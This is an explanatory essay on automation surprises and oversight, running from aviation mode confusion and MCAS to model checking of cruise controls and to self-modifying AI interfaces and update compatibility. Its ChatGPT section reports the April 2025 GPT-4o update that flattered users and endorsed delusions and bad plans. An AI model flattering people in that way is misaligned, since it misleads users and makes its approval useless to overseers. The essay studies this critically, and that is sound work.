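The aircraft hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, about 45 seconds after it began to descend. It should have been at about 4,300 feet at that point, according to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a summary by RVS, a computer science group in Bielefeld. The captain first remarked on the descent after about 30 seconds. Fifteen seconds later an automatic voice called out "two hundred", the height in feet above the ground, and the aircraft crashed almost immediately.

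The investigators knew how fast the aircraft had descended and that nobody had corrected it, but they did not know for certain why. According to the FAA's summary, they thought it "quite probable" that the crew had confused the modes or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control unit had failed. The Commission of Investigation also looked into one of the same captain's flights from seven weeks earlier, when another A320 began descending at 5,000 feet a minute and he overrode the autopilot. Air Inter and the manufacturer never found the cause, but suggested wind or the captain's use of the airbrakes.

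The confusing display was one of several problems. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61, and the Commission of Investigation considered both too inexperienced on the type to be well matched. They had never flown together, and they communicated badly. Air traffic control had brought them in slightly to one side of the correct course, and both were concentrating on returning to it. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain.

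The Commission of Investigation recommended that the window show the two values in unmistakable units, and that the target also appear on the main flight display, where pilots look to see what the aircraft is doing. The display changed after the accident to show a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-3300".

### The same mistake with twelve pilots

The Strasbourg investigators could only infer what the crew believed. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, recreated the suspected mistake in a simulator at MIT, where they could watch pilots respond and question them afterwards. They told 12 airline pilots that the study was about landing in poor visibility. Each pilot flew approaches at a set angle and asked an experimenter acting as co-pilot to enter the settings. On the fourth approach, the experimenter secretly selected vertical speed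 mode, so the aircraft descended at 3,200 feet a minute instead of 3.2 degrees.

Of the 12 pilots, one noticed immediately and another took over after losing about 1,500 feet. Six more acted only after losing about 2,800 feet, which takes a little over 50 seconds at 3,200 feet a minute. By then they were roughly 500 feet above the ground, possibly too late to avoid a crash. The remaining four never acted and hit the ground.

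All 12 pilots noticed something odd and commented on the rate of descent, and most also mentioned their speed or altitude. But only one worked out that the mode was wrong. Some asked for airbrakes or a slightly shallower angle, which made sense only if the aircraft was still in flight path angle mode. Others thought the steep descent might be what the angle required. The mode label was correct throughout, but only two pilots noticed it, and only after they had taken control.

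This timed test covers nearly the whole argument about oversight, from a changed mode to a false belief to a late intervention. It probably overstates how often airline crews would fail. None of the pilots had flown an A320, and flight path angle mode was new to them. The briefing had directed their attention to finding the runway, and no second pilot was checking the instruments independently. Several pilots suggested separating the controls or making the labels more distinct, but Johnson and Pritchett had no comparison group with a clearer display, so the experiment can't show how many of the pilots would have reacted sooner with those changes.

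### MCAS: automation that pilots had not heard of

The A320's manuals described both descent modes, but Boeing left a new automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. Pilots who already flew the 737 switched to the MAX after a short computer course that did not mention MCAS.

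On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew kept trimming the nose back up and MCAS kept pushing it down until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic stabiliser movements that pushed the nose down, but it did not interrupt MCAS. A pilot who relied on experience with the older aircraft would have been wrong about what a basic control did.

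A different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. At the suggestion of a third pilot in the cockpit, they used a pair of switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor, and they landed safely. So a crew could stop MCAS without knowing it existed, as Boeing had assumed during certification. But Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, while several alarms were going off.

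After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS, but this did not prevent a second accident. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew in the same situation did use the cut-off switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that moves the stabiliser. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. In Sterz and colleagues' terms for oversight, the Lion Air crew lacked epistemic access, whereas the Ethiopian crew had some of it but had lost much of their causal power.

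Before US regulators let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors, act only once each time the nose rises too high, and never push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the controls. Pilots now train for MCAS in a simulator.

Boeing introduced MCAS with the 737 MAX, and everyone who flew the MAX had the same version, whereas an AI interface might generate a new button while someone is using it. The pilots' beliefs still went out of date, as users' beliefs can when an AI interface changes itself. They had been right about the older 737, and the MAX looked and felt much the same, partly because Boeing had designed MCAS to make it handle like the older model.

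### How often surprises happen, and how much they matter

Accidents give a biased picture of automation's effects. Woods and Sarter, who spent years documenting its problems, accept that it has also made flying safer and cheaper. Mauro and colleagues credit it with more precise navigation and fewer problems from pilot fatigue. Airbus's published statistics show fewer fatal accidents per flight among jets with flight management systems than among earlier generations. Newer jets also have better engines and better-trained pilots, so automation doesn't explain the whole difference, but it is hard to argue from this record that pilots would be safer without it.

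Ground proximity warnings are an example of automation that helps people oversee an aircraft. The United States began to require the system on large airliners in 1975. In the five years before that, the country averaged 2.8 accidents a year in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground. The FAA lists only three after 1978, one in 1985 and two in 1989. Other things improved over the same period, so the warnings may not account for all of the drop. But US crews filed 64 confidential reports of such warnings from 1983 to early 1991, and in at least 35 they said the warning had prevented an accident.

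A survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots suggests that automation surprises are common in routine flying but seldom serious. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, estimated that each pilot had about three a year. Less experienced pilots had more, as did those using more complex modes or on duty for more than eight hours. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analysed the same survey and found that in 90% of the cases pilots described, the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state. Only one case resulted in damage to an aircraft. They estimated that each pilot had a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

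The typical pilot in the survey made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one per 110 flights. That is tolerable for an individual, but an airline with 3,000 such pilots would have about 1,000 reportable surprises a year, or perhaps half that if both pilots on each flight counted the same surprise. A very small share of these could produce an accident every few decades.

These figures include only the confusions that pilots noticed, because the researchers asked about the last time a pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" A crew that misread a mode and changed it for some other reason would have had nothing to report. The question's wording may also help explain why 89% of pilots said they discovered the problem themselves, while only 7% credited an alert and 5% a colleague.

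De Boer and Dekker asked whether surprises happen because pilots trust the automation too much or because it is hard to understand. They argued that if overtrust were the main cause, a surprise should sharply reduce a pilot's trust. But 59% of pilots said their trust had not changed at all, and only 12% blamed excessive trust or complacency for the event. De Boer and Dekker therefore favour the view that the automation is hard to understand. Their evidence is only suggestive, because complacent pilots may not recognise their own complacency. Pilots most often blamed a system malfunction (63% of cases). De Boer and Dekker interpret this mostly as misunderstanding, because aviation systems rarely fail, but they did not check the individual cases.

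The survey's reassuring numbers are compatible with the alarming ones from MIT. Woods and Sarter argue that skilled crews usually catch a misunderstanding before it does harm, and that accidents happen when several other things also go wrong. At Strasbourg, those other things included a late change of plan, an inexperienced crew who barely communicated, and the missing alarm.

### What carries over to AI interfaces

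Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. An AI assistant that pays bills under a standing authorisation can easily meet all three conditions, even if it never changes its interface again.

Users of self-modifying interfaces can overlook accurate labels, as pilots did. The A320 and the MIT simulator both displayed the active mode correctly, and the text above the "Approve" button in April was also accurate. People busy with a task tend to watch the result they care about, and they notice a wrong mode when the result looks strange. Designers can therefore show a setting's consequences instead of its name. For example, the April form could have listed the payments it would allow over the next three months, with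 "no limit" in the amount column.

Pilots may benefit from displays that show what the automation has done and is about to do, as Sarter and Woods proposed. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues at NASA tested a preview of the aircraft's future path with ten airline crews. A flight computer can calculate such a preview because it follows fixed rules. An assistant built on a language model often can't produce an exact preview of its actions, so its designers may have to show the limits on those actions instead, such as the largest payment it can make without the user's approval.

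These numbers do not apply directly to AI interfaces. Flight management systems are far more complicated than a payment form, and pilots use them under time pressure. But pilots also learn them in classrooms and simulators, must pass a four-hour simulator check, and fly with a colleague who is supposed to catch their mistakes. Most users of an AI assistant have none of this, and many are not watching it at all.

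The biggest difference from a self-modifying interface is that the pilots' system stays the same between updates, so what they learn about it remains useful. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, five of the six trainees at some point entered a new target and forgot to activate a mode that would act on it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. A stable system also lets engineers list every mode and check the design for features likely to confuse users before anyone uses it, as researchers have done with a car's cruise control. If an assistant rewrites its controls every month, its users may never become experienced with them, and engineers have no complete list of modes to check.

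Sarter and Woods came across a mild version of this problem by accident. During their survey, the airline's 737s were running three slightly different versions of the flight management software. The pilots sent in 54 reports of trouble entering data, and Sarter and Woods attribute many of these to the differences between versions. An entry that worked in one aircraft produced only the message "Invalid Entry" in another, even though the keyboard and the task were the same. Pilots often ran into this when they were short of time, and in some cases it contributed to their flying at the wrong altitude.

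A ground proximity warning sounds when the ground is too close, whatever mode the pilots think they are in, so it does not depend on their keeping track of the automation. A bank could protect the electricity customer in a similar way by holding any payment several times larger than usual until the customer confirms it. The bank would not need to know what the assistant's form had looked like in April, but it would need to avoid too many false alarms. Air Inter tried ground proximity warnings in the 1970s and decided against them, largely because so many of the alerts were false. By 1992 the technology had improved and the airline had started buying the equipment for its A320s, but it had not yet begun to install it.

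## A cruise control checked against its driver's mental model

One rainy night Asaf Degani, who studies how people work with automated machines, was driving in slow traffic and set his cruise control to 40 mph. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten about the cruise control. At his exit he lifted his foot, planning to coast down the ramp and take the bend at the end slowly. The cruise control kicked in just below 40 mph. The jolt made Degani lose control as the car entered an intersection, which was luckily empty.

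Andre and Degani used the incident to show how designers could find such a fault before anyone drives the car. They listed every change in the cruise control's state and found only one that the driver didn't command, the return to automatic control when the car slows to the set speed. The car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged, and its switches looked the same whether the system was idle or waiting to take over. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly would have had to remember which state it was in.

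### Two diagrams, run together

Degani and Michael Heymann developed a general method for finding such faults. They draw one diagram of the machine's states and another of the states in the user's mental model, run the two together, and search for pairs of states that don't match. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, list three types of pair that the search looks for:

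- In an error state, the user believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another.
- In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the user's model doesn't include.
- In an augmenting state, the user's model includes a change that the machine can't make.

A simplified version of Degani's cruise control, set to 40 mph and without a "resume" button, has three states.

| State | Who controls the speed | What changes the state |
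|---|---|---|
| Standby | Driver | Pressing "set" leads to Holding |
| Holding | Car | The accelerator leads to Overridden, the brake to Standby |
| Overridden | Driver | "Set" leads to Holding, the brake to Standby. **If the speed falls to 40 mph, the car returns to Holding by itself** |

Suppose the driver thinks the accelerator cancels the cruise control, as the brake does. (Degani had only forgotten the system was on, but that left him with the same expectation.) This driver's mental model has two states, "I control the speed" and "the car controls the speed". Pressing "set" gives control to the car, and pressing either pedal takes it back.

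The search starts with the cruise control in Standby and the driver in control, then tries every possible event from each pair it reaches.

| Cruise control | Who the driver thinks is in control | What can happen next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | Driver | "Set": Holding, and the driver thinks the car is in control | Match |
| Holding | Car | Accelerator: Overridden. Brake: Standby. Either way, the driver thinks they are in control | Match |
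| Overridden | Driver | "Set" or brake: as above. Speed falls to 40: Holding, but the driver still thinks they are in control | Blocking state |
| Holding | Driver | "Set", accelerator or brake: the driver's belief becomes correct again | Error state |

Three machine states and two beliefs make six possible pairs, and the search reaches four of them. Degani was in the last of these on the ramp. For the ten miles before that, he was in the blocking state. He correctly believed that he controlled the speed, but he was wrong about what would happen at 40 mph, and nothing that happened at 60 mph could have shown him his mistake.

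One repair is to remove the automatic return, so that the accelerator cancels the cruise control as the driver expects. The Overridden state disappears, and the search finds only the two matching pairs. But some drivers like to speed up to overtake and then let the car settle back to 40. In the repaired car, they would be in an augmenting state, waiting for the car to hold a speed while it kept slowing down.

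The other repair keeps the automatic return and adds a light that is on in both Holding and Overridden. A driver about to lift their foot can then see whether the car will take over at 40 mph, provided they look at the light and know what it means.

### Searching every state by computer

Anyone can search six pairs by hand, but real systems have far too many. Model checking automatically searches all the states a system can reach. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applied it to an autopilot problem that NASA researchers had seen in a flight simulator.

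Pilots of the MD-88 could arm an "altitude capture" function to stop a climb at a chosen height. The autopilot disarmed this function slightly before the aircraft reached that height, when it switched to a separate mode for levelling off, though a pilot might reasonably believe the function stayed armed until the aircraft got there. If the pilot adjusted the rate of climb after the switch, the autopilot left the levelling-off mode and nothing remained to stop the climb. One captain made this adjustment a tenth of a second after the display showed the switch. He said "Oops, it didn't arm" as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

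Rushby wrote out the autopilot's modes and the pilot's belief as rules for a program called Murφ, which found this sequence of events in 0.24 seconds. He then tried a repair that two other researchers, Leveson and Palmer, had proposed after examining the design by hand. Their repair kept the capture function armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. Murφ found that telling the autopilot to hold its current altitude would now disarm the capture function without the pilot expecting it. Rushby changed the design again, and Murφ found that a pilot who pressed the capture button a second time, to cancel, might still find the aircraft levelling off. After one more change, the program searched all the states and found no mismatch.

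Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief at any moment, which produced many errors. He then added a light that showed whether the capture function was armed, and had the pilot read it before every action. With the light, the pilot could always predict the result of their own actions.

These models were small, with 7 to 14 states, and Rushby did not know how closely they matched the real autopilot. But he argued that searching all of a simplified model usually reveals more problems than testing part of the real system, since test pilots can try only a small fraction of the possible situations. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, also looked for causes of confusion among drivers, and found 23 transitions where a specification left the system's behaviour ambiguous and 52 that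 broke at least one of their rules about what the interface should tell the driver.

### When the car changes its own light

Rushby's repairs show that a check covers only the version checked, even when an expert makes a change to remove a surprise. This also applies to changes the software makes to itself.

Suppose the cruise control has its new light and passed the check with a driver who reads the light before lifting their foot. The car's software also tidies the dashboard by hiding whatever seems unnecessary. Because the light is on for long stretches when the driver is controlling the speed, the software turns it off in those periods.

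| Cruise control | Light as designed | Light after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | Off | Off |
| Overridden | On | Off |
| Holding | On | On |

The cruise control works as before, and the new light is accurate, since it is on whenever the car controls the speed and off whenever the driver does. But a driver doing 60 mph with the cruise control overridden now sees no light, which used to mean that the car would not take over. When they lift their foot and slow to 40 mph, they are in the same error state as Degani. A careful driver may be worse off than with no light, because checking the dashboard seems to confirm their mistaken belief. Reading a notice about the change would help only a little, since an unlit light could now mean either Standby or Overridden.

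A new search would find this error immediately, as long as it used the meaning of the light that the driver had already learned. If engineers updated the driver's diagram along with the car's, they would be assuming that the driver had already learned the change. Rushby suggested a similar test for pilots changing aircraft, checking a mental model of the Airbus A320 against the actual A340 to see what the training should emphasise. Users of software that changes itself face a smaller version of the same transition with every update.

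Some evidence from real drivers suggests that they carry old beliefs over to an updated system. Kim (2024), in *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, studied how people understand driver-assistance systems after a manufacturer changes them remotely. Features that stayed the same helped people understand the new system, and inconsistent ones made it harder. Trying the new system didn't always help. People who had tried a collision-warning system were more confident that they understood it but didn't understand it any better.

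The tidying software also needs a record that the light matters. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that modify themselves, recommends recording what each safety check depends on, so that editing any of those things triggers a new check. The cruise control passed its check because of the light, so a change to the light should trigger a new check, even if the change looks cosmetic.

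Comparing the new version with the old one can catch changes that look harmless in isolation. Both versions would have passed a test of the light's accuracy. *DoppelVet* (2026) describes the same problem in AI agents that update themselves, where a harmful update and a safe one can give an agent's built-in verifier identical evidence. It proposes comparing versions before keeping an update. Over ten rounds of self-updating, this cut the share of runs in which safety got worse from 30.39% to 0.43%.

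### Changes that stay within a proven limit

Designers can avoid some of this re-checking by proving in advance that a whole class of changes is safe. Bredereke and Lankenau's definition of mode confusion suggests how. Under that definition, the machine must do only what the user's mental model allows and never block what the model requires, a relationship computer scientists call refinement. The mental model can allow more than one outcome. For example, someone who dials a phone number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone, so neither is a surprise.

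If a driver expects only that the car will settle at 40 mph within a few seconds, the software can change how gently the car reaches that speed without contradicting the driver's belief. Engineers could prove once that every version within set limits fits the driver's model, and the car could then switch between those versions freely. The limits would have to cover the display too, for example by requiring the light to stay on in Overridden. A catalogue of approved screen components limits a generated interface in a similar way.

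*SEVerA* (2026) takes this approach with self-evolving agents. A language model writes new versions of an agent's program, and a verifier rejects any that might break a fixed specification on some input. The system then chooses among the remaining versions by how well they perform. Software should not be able to modify the verifier that checks it. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents can rewrite their methods for proving theorems, but not the program that checks whether a proof is correct.

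Without such limits, the problem may have no general solution. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers systems that can rewrite themselves by any rule a computer can follow, and proves that some questions about how one version relates to the next are undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer them in every case. A cruise control with a fixed, finite set of states doesn't have this problem, no matter how often its software changes the transitions between them.

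Checking each version is also getting easier. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification practical for much more software, because a small proof checker can reject any invalid proof a language model writes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) proved properties of a small operating system in its compiled form, where any edit to the source code can break proofs throughout. An AI agent repaired all the proofs within several hours of each change. That is fast enough for a monthly update, but not for a screen that a model writes while the user waits.

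### Whose mental model?

Even a perfect search depends on an accurate diagram of the user's mental model. For *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of cars that came with adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a distance from the car in front, and found that 17.1% wrongly believed their car didn't have it. An engineer who based the diagram on the owner's manual would start with the wrong diagram for about one in six of these drivers.

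Norman found that one person's model also changes over time. Bredereke and Lankenau add that during a task, users concentrate on the part of their knowledge that seems relevant. They still think an imperfect diagram is useful, since a problem it reveals may well affect other people too. Rushby likewise wanted to find designs that would mislead a reasonable user, and did not need to know what any particular pilot believed. This makes the method better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If the search finds an error, designers know of at least one plausible belief that leads to trouble, but even if it finds none, some drivers may hold a belief that nobody checked.

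Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, try to avoid guessing by running a psychological simulation of a driver and having an algorithm learn a small state diagram from its behaviour. They then search for a way to keep the car safe whatever the simulated driver does within that diagram. The diagram is still an approximation, because the simulation is too complex for a finite diagram to capture exactly. The simulated driver also may not behave like a real one.

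The diagrams also leave out attention. In the cruise control example, the driver always sees the light and interprets it correctly, whereas the pilots in the MIT simulator overlooked an accurate label. Novakazi had 16 people use a car on a public highway that simulated two levels of automation, with two different interfaces. Some drivers confused the modes whichever interface they had, and their preconceptions about the automation were a major cause. Adding an indicator may not help drivers much if they are already sure what the car will do.

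### Systems without a small diagram

Engineers design a cruise control to have only a handful of states. A language model's response can depend on everything in the conversation so far, so nobody can list its states in the same way. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that model checking is possible in small, artificial environments, where researchers can prompt the language model for its action in every state and then search the results. Running the language model took most of the computing time, so the approach is hard to extend to an assistant with millions of possible situations.

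Agents may be simpler in practice than this suggests. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracted compact state diagrams from records of agents' actions, and used them to predict an agent's next step and spot runs that were likely to fail. Such a diagram could help a user form a reasonable model of an agent, but it contains only the behavior that was recorded. If Degani had recorded his cruise control only on drives where he never overrode it, the diagram would have omitted the automatic return.

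Designers can instead put the language model inside a small state diagram of their own. *MarkovSim* (2026), an agent for engineering simulations, drafts a plan in one state, asks an engineer for information or a review in another, and moves on only once the engineer approves. The language model writes the plan, but the steps around it are fixed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how a model checker can analyze such a system. The checker treats the language model as able to take any available action, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to an unsafe state.

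This check would have caught the problem with the electricity bill. In March, the only route from "bill received" to "bill paid" went through the "Approve" button, but the April form added a route that bypassed it. A search comparing the April form with the user's March model would have found a blocking state as soon as the user approved the first bill, two months before the wrong payment. The search would not have needed to predict the language model's output, but it would have needed a diagram of the payment routes that the assistant could not change without triggering the search.

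## ChatGPT updates: new behaviour behind the same screen

Engineers can compare two versions of a payment form state by state, but not two versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, can also change how the chatbot answers without changing anything on the screen, as it did by mistake in April 2025.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, without changing the model's name. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea they proposed, and according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it even supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem too, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring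 the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI published a longer account three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). To train an update, OpenAI has the model answer many prompts, rates the answers on several measures called reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

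The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to seek people's approval instead of giving them better answers. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, accuses OpenAI of failing to test for an obvious problem and ignoring the experts who noticed it. OpenAI says the warning was vaguer, because the testers mostly worried about tone and did not name sycophancy.

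OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it to users, and its release notes gave little detail. Boeing had similarly left MCAS out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual.

Flattery makes a system harder to oversee because it makes the system's approval less informative. Suppose half of a user's business plans are good. The old version praises 80% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones, so a praised plan has an 80% chance of being good. The new version praises 95% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones, which cuts that chance to 54%. A user who still trusts praise as much as before will go ahead with far more bad plans, and has little reason to complain about being praised.

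The real update was easy to notice because the praise was so extravagant. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that ChatGPT was calling people brilliant and even divine, and asked when users would be able to understand how the model changed from day to day. If the share of bad plans that ChatGPT praised had risen only from 20% to 30%, users might never have noticed, even though the chance that a praised plan was good would have dropped from 80% to 73%. The complaints don't show how many people acted on bad advice before the rollback.

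OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users like the new version. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It said it would give users more control, including a choice of personalities.

### Why a better system can make a worse team

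The April update made ChatGPT worse, but an update that makes a system more accurate can also mislead its users. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI system predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting its advice on them.

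Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right)

Suppose that out of 100 cases, the old version gets 80 right and the new one gets 85.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
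| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Compatibility is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. The new version makes 15 mistakes instead of 20, but 10 of them are in cases where users had learned to trust the system.

To study how people cope with such updates, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted every answer would break even. To earn money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, such as on blue squares. The game assigned defects at random, so workers couldn't learn to spot them without help.

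With these payments, the update in the table would have very different effects on a careful worker and a careless one.

| Earnings over 100 cases | Old version | New version, same habits | New version, once the worker has learned its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the 80 answers the old version got right | $3.20 | $1.20 | $3.40 |
| Accepts every answer | $0 | $1.00 | Not applicable |

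An incompatible update is worst for the people who best understood the old version. The careful worker loses almost two-thirds of their earnings, while the careless one gains a dollar.

In the experiment, workers judged 150 objects, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. For one group, the new mistakes were a subset of the old ones (only small blue squares, for example), and the team's score improved. For another group, Marvin began making mistakes on objects it had judged correctly before. These workers scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. Their performance later stabilised.

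Workers in the game saw the result of every decision immediately, which must have helped them adjust. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to start a business may not see the result for a year, and by then OpenAI will probably have updated the model several times.

Ordinary training does little to prevent incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained programs on 200 examples and then on 5,000, for three tasks: predicting whether a convict would reoffend, whether a patient would die in hospital and whether a borrower would fail to repay. The extra data improved every program, but the new versions got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old versions had got right. The lowest figure was for one of the programs that predicted deaths.

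Their remedy is to penalise new mistakes during training. A program normally learns by minimising a loss, *L*, which is larger the less probability the program gives to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty for cases that the old version got right, so the loss becomes:

- (1 + *λ*)*L* if the old version was right
- *L* if the old version was wrong

If *λ* is 0, training proceeds as usual. If *λ* is 1, a mistake counts double in a case that the old version got right. Raising *λ* at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could require a real loss. Training the new version to imitate the old one's confidence in each answer worked less well, because that confidence was not a reliable guide.

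The score doesn't show whether the ten new mistakes follow a pattern that users could learn to avoid, such as errors on elderly patients. The mistakes also don't all matter to every user. A doctor who always double-checks the advice on elderly patients would lose nothing if that advice got worse. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility with one person's mental model, which counts only the cases where that person trusts the system.

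OpenAI's trial with users measured whether they liked the new version of GPT-4o, and a version that stops criticising people's plans can do well on that measure. Although ChatGPT's answers are often hard to mark as right or wrong, OpenAI could have collected bad plans that the old version had criticised and counted how many the new version criticised too.

### Explaining how an AI works may not help people catch its mistakes

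Companies could also teach users about each new version. Bansal and colleagues doubt this is always practical, because updates may be frequent and the changes too complicated to summarise. It is also unclear what users should learn. *From Use to Oversight* tested whether people who understand how an AI writing assistant works are better at catching its mistakes.

The researchers recruited 48 people with little knowledge of such tools. Each wrote a cover letter for a customer service job in 15 to 20 minutes. When participants pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had programmed it to put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Participants could also type instructions to steer the suggestions.

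Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including how a language model generates likely continuations and how the program filters them. The researchers expected the second group to catch more mistakes. In a pilot with eight people, flawed suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who saw the longer video, against 22% for the others. In the main experiment, the group that saw the longer video had the higher percentage.

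| | Shown how to use it | Also shown how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the program filters suggestions | 21% | 79% |
| Flawed share of the suggestions they accepted | 15% | 23% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Share of the letter they wrote themselves | 61% | 58% |
| Ease of use, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

Both groups chose with some care, since they picked flawed suggestions less often than the 40% expected from accepting suggestions at random. But the people who knew more about the assistant handed in letters with significantly more language errors. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how much they edited them or how much control they felt they had. Their letters were also about equally relevant, clear and appropriate in tone.

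This is weak evidence that explanations do harm. The researchers looked at the flawed suggestions only after finding more errors in the finished letters, and the gap between 15% and 23% could be chance. Only 42% of the better-informed group were native English speakers, against 67% of the other group. After the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in flawed suggestions per word was no longer statistically significant. The difference in ease of use was also not significant once they corrected for the number of ratings they had compared. Still, if understanding the assistant had made people much better at catching mistakes, the experiment would probably have shown it.

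The researchers suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. Hearing about the filter may have had this effect, since people could easily assume it removed mistakes. The researchers also suggest that the better-informed group may have paid more attention to the content of the suggestions than to their spelling.

The longer video covered how the assistant produced its suggestions, but not where they were likely to be wrong. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' game knew nothing about how Marvin worked, but did well by learning that it failed on blue squares. If the same is true of ChatGPT, telling users in April 2025 that OpenAI had added a new reward signal would have helped them less than telling them that ChatGPT had become less likely to criticise a bad plan.

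*From Use to Oversight* recommends giving people help while they work, such as indicators of how reliable a suggestion is. It notes that updates can quickly make users' mental models out of date. Its experiment tested whether knowing more improves oversight, but the assistant never changed, so the experiment did not test what happens when users' knowledge is outdated.

### Update notices and version pinning

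OpenAI now announces some smaller changes to its models. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record two updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's most-used model, on 28 May and 24 June 2026. The model kept the same name both times. In the first notice, OpenAI promised more natural answers with fewer bullet points and told users they would lose an editing feature called canvas. In the second, it promised better advice and closer attention to complex instructions.

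OpenAI did not mention in either notice anything the new version did less well, although it had promised in 2025 to explain known limitations. It also said in the June notice that the model should adapt more effectively when users push back on an answer. That is an improvement when the user is right, but a model that adapts too readily when the user is wrong is being sycophantic, and users could not tell from the notice how often this would happen. An example of a mistaken objection that the model still resists would have been more informative.

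Version pinning would let users stay on a fixed version until they choose to move to a new one. ChatGPT offers a limited form of this. OpenAI generally keeps a model available for 90 days after releasing its successor, though it gave users of GPT-4.5 only 30 days' notice before retiring it in June 2026. Even while a model is available, its behaviour can change under the same name, as it did with the two updates to GPT-5.5 Instant.

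The model behind an old conversation can also change. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 on 12 June 2026, conversations that had used it automatically continued on GPT-5.5. A user who returned to a long discussion of their finances would have found the earlier answers still there, but a different model would have written the next one.

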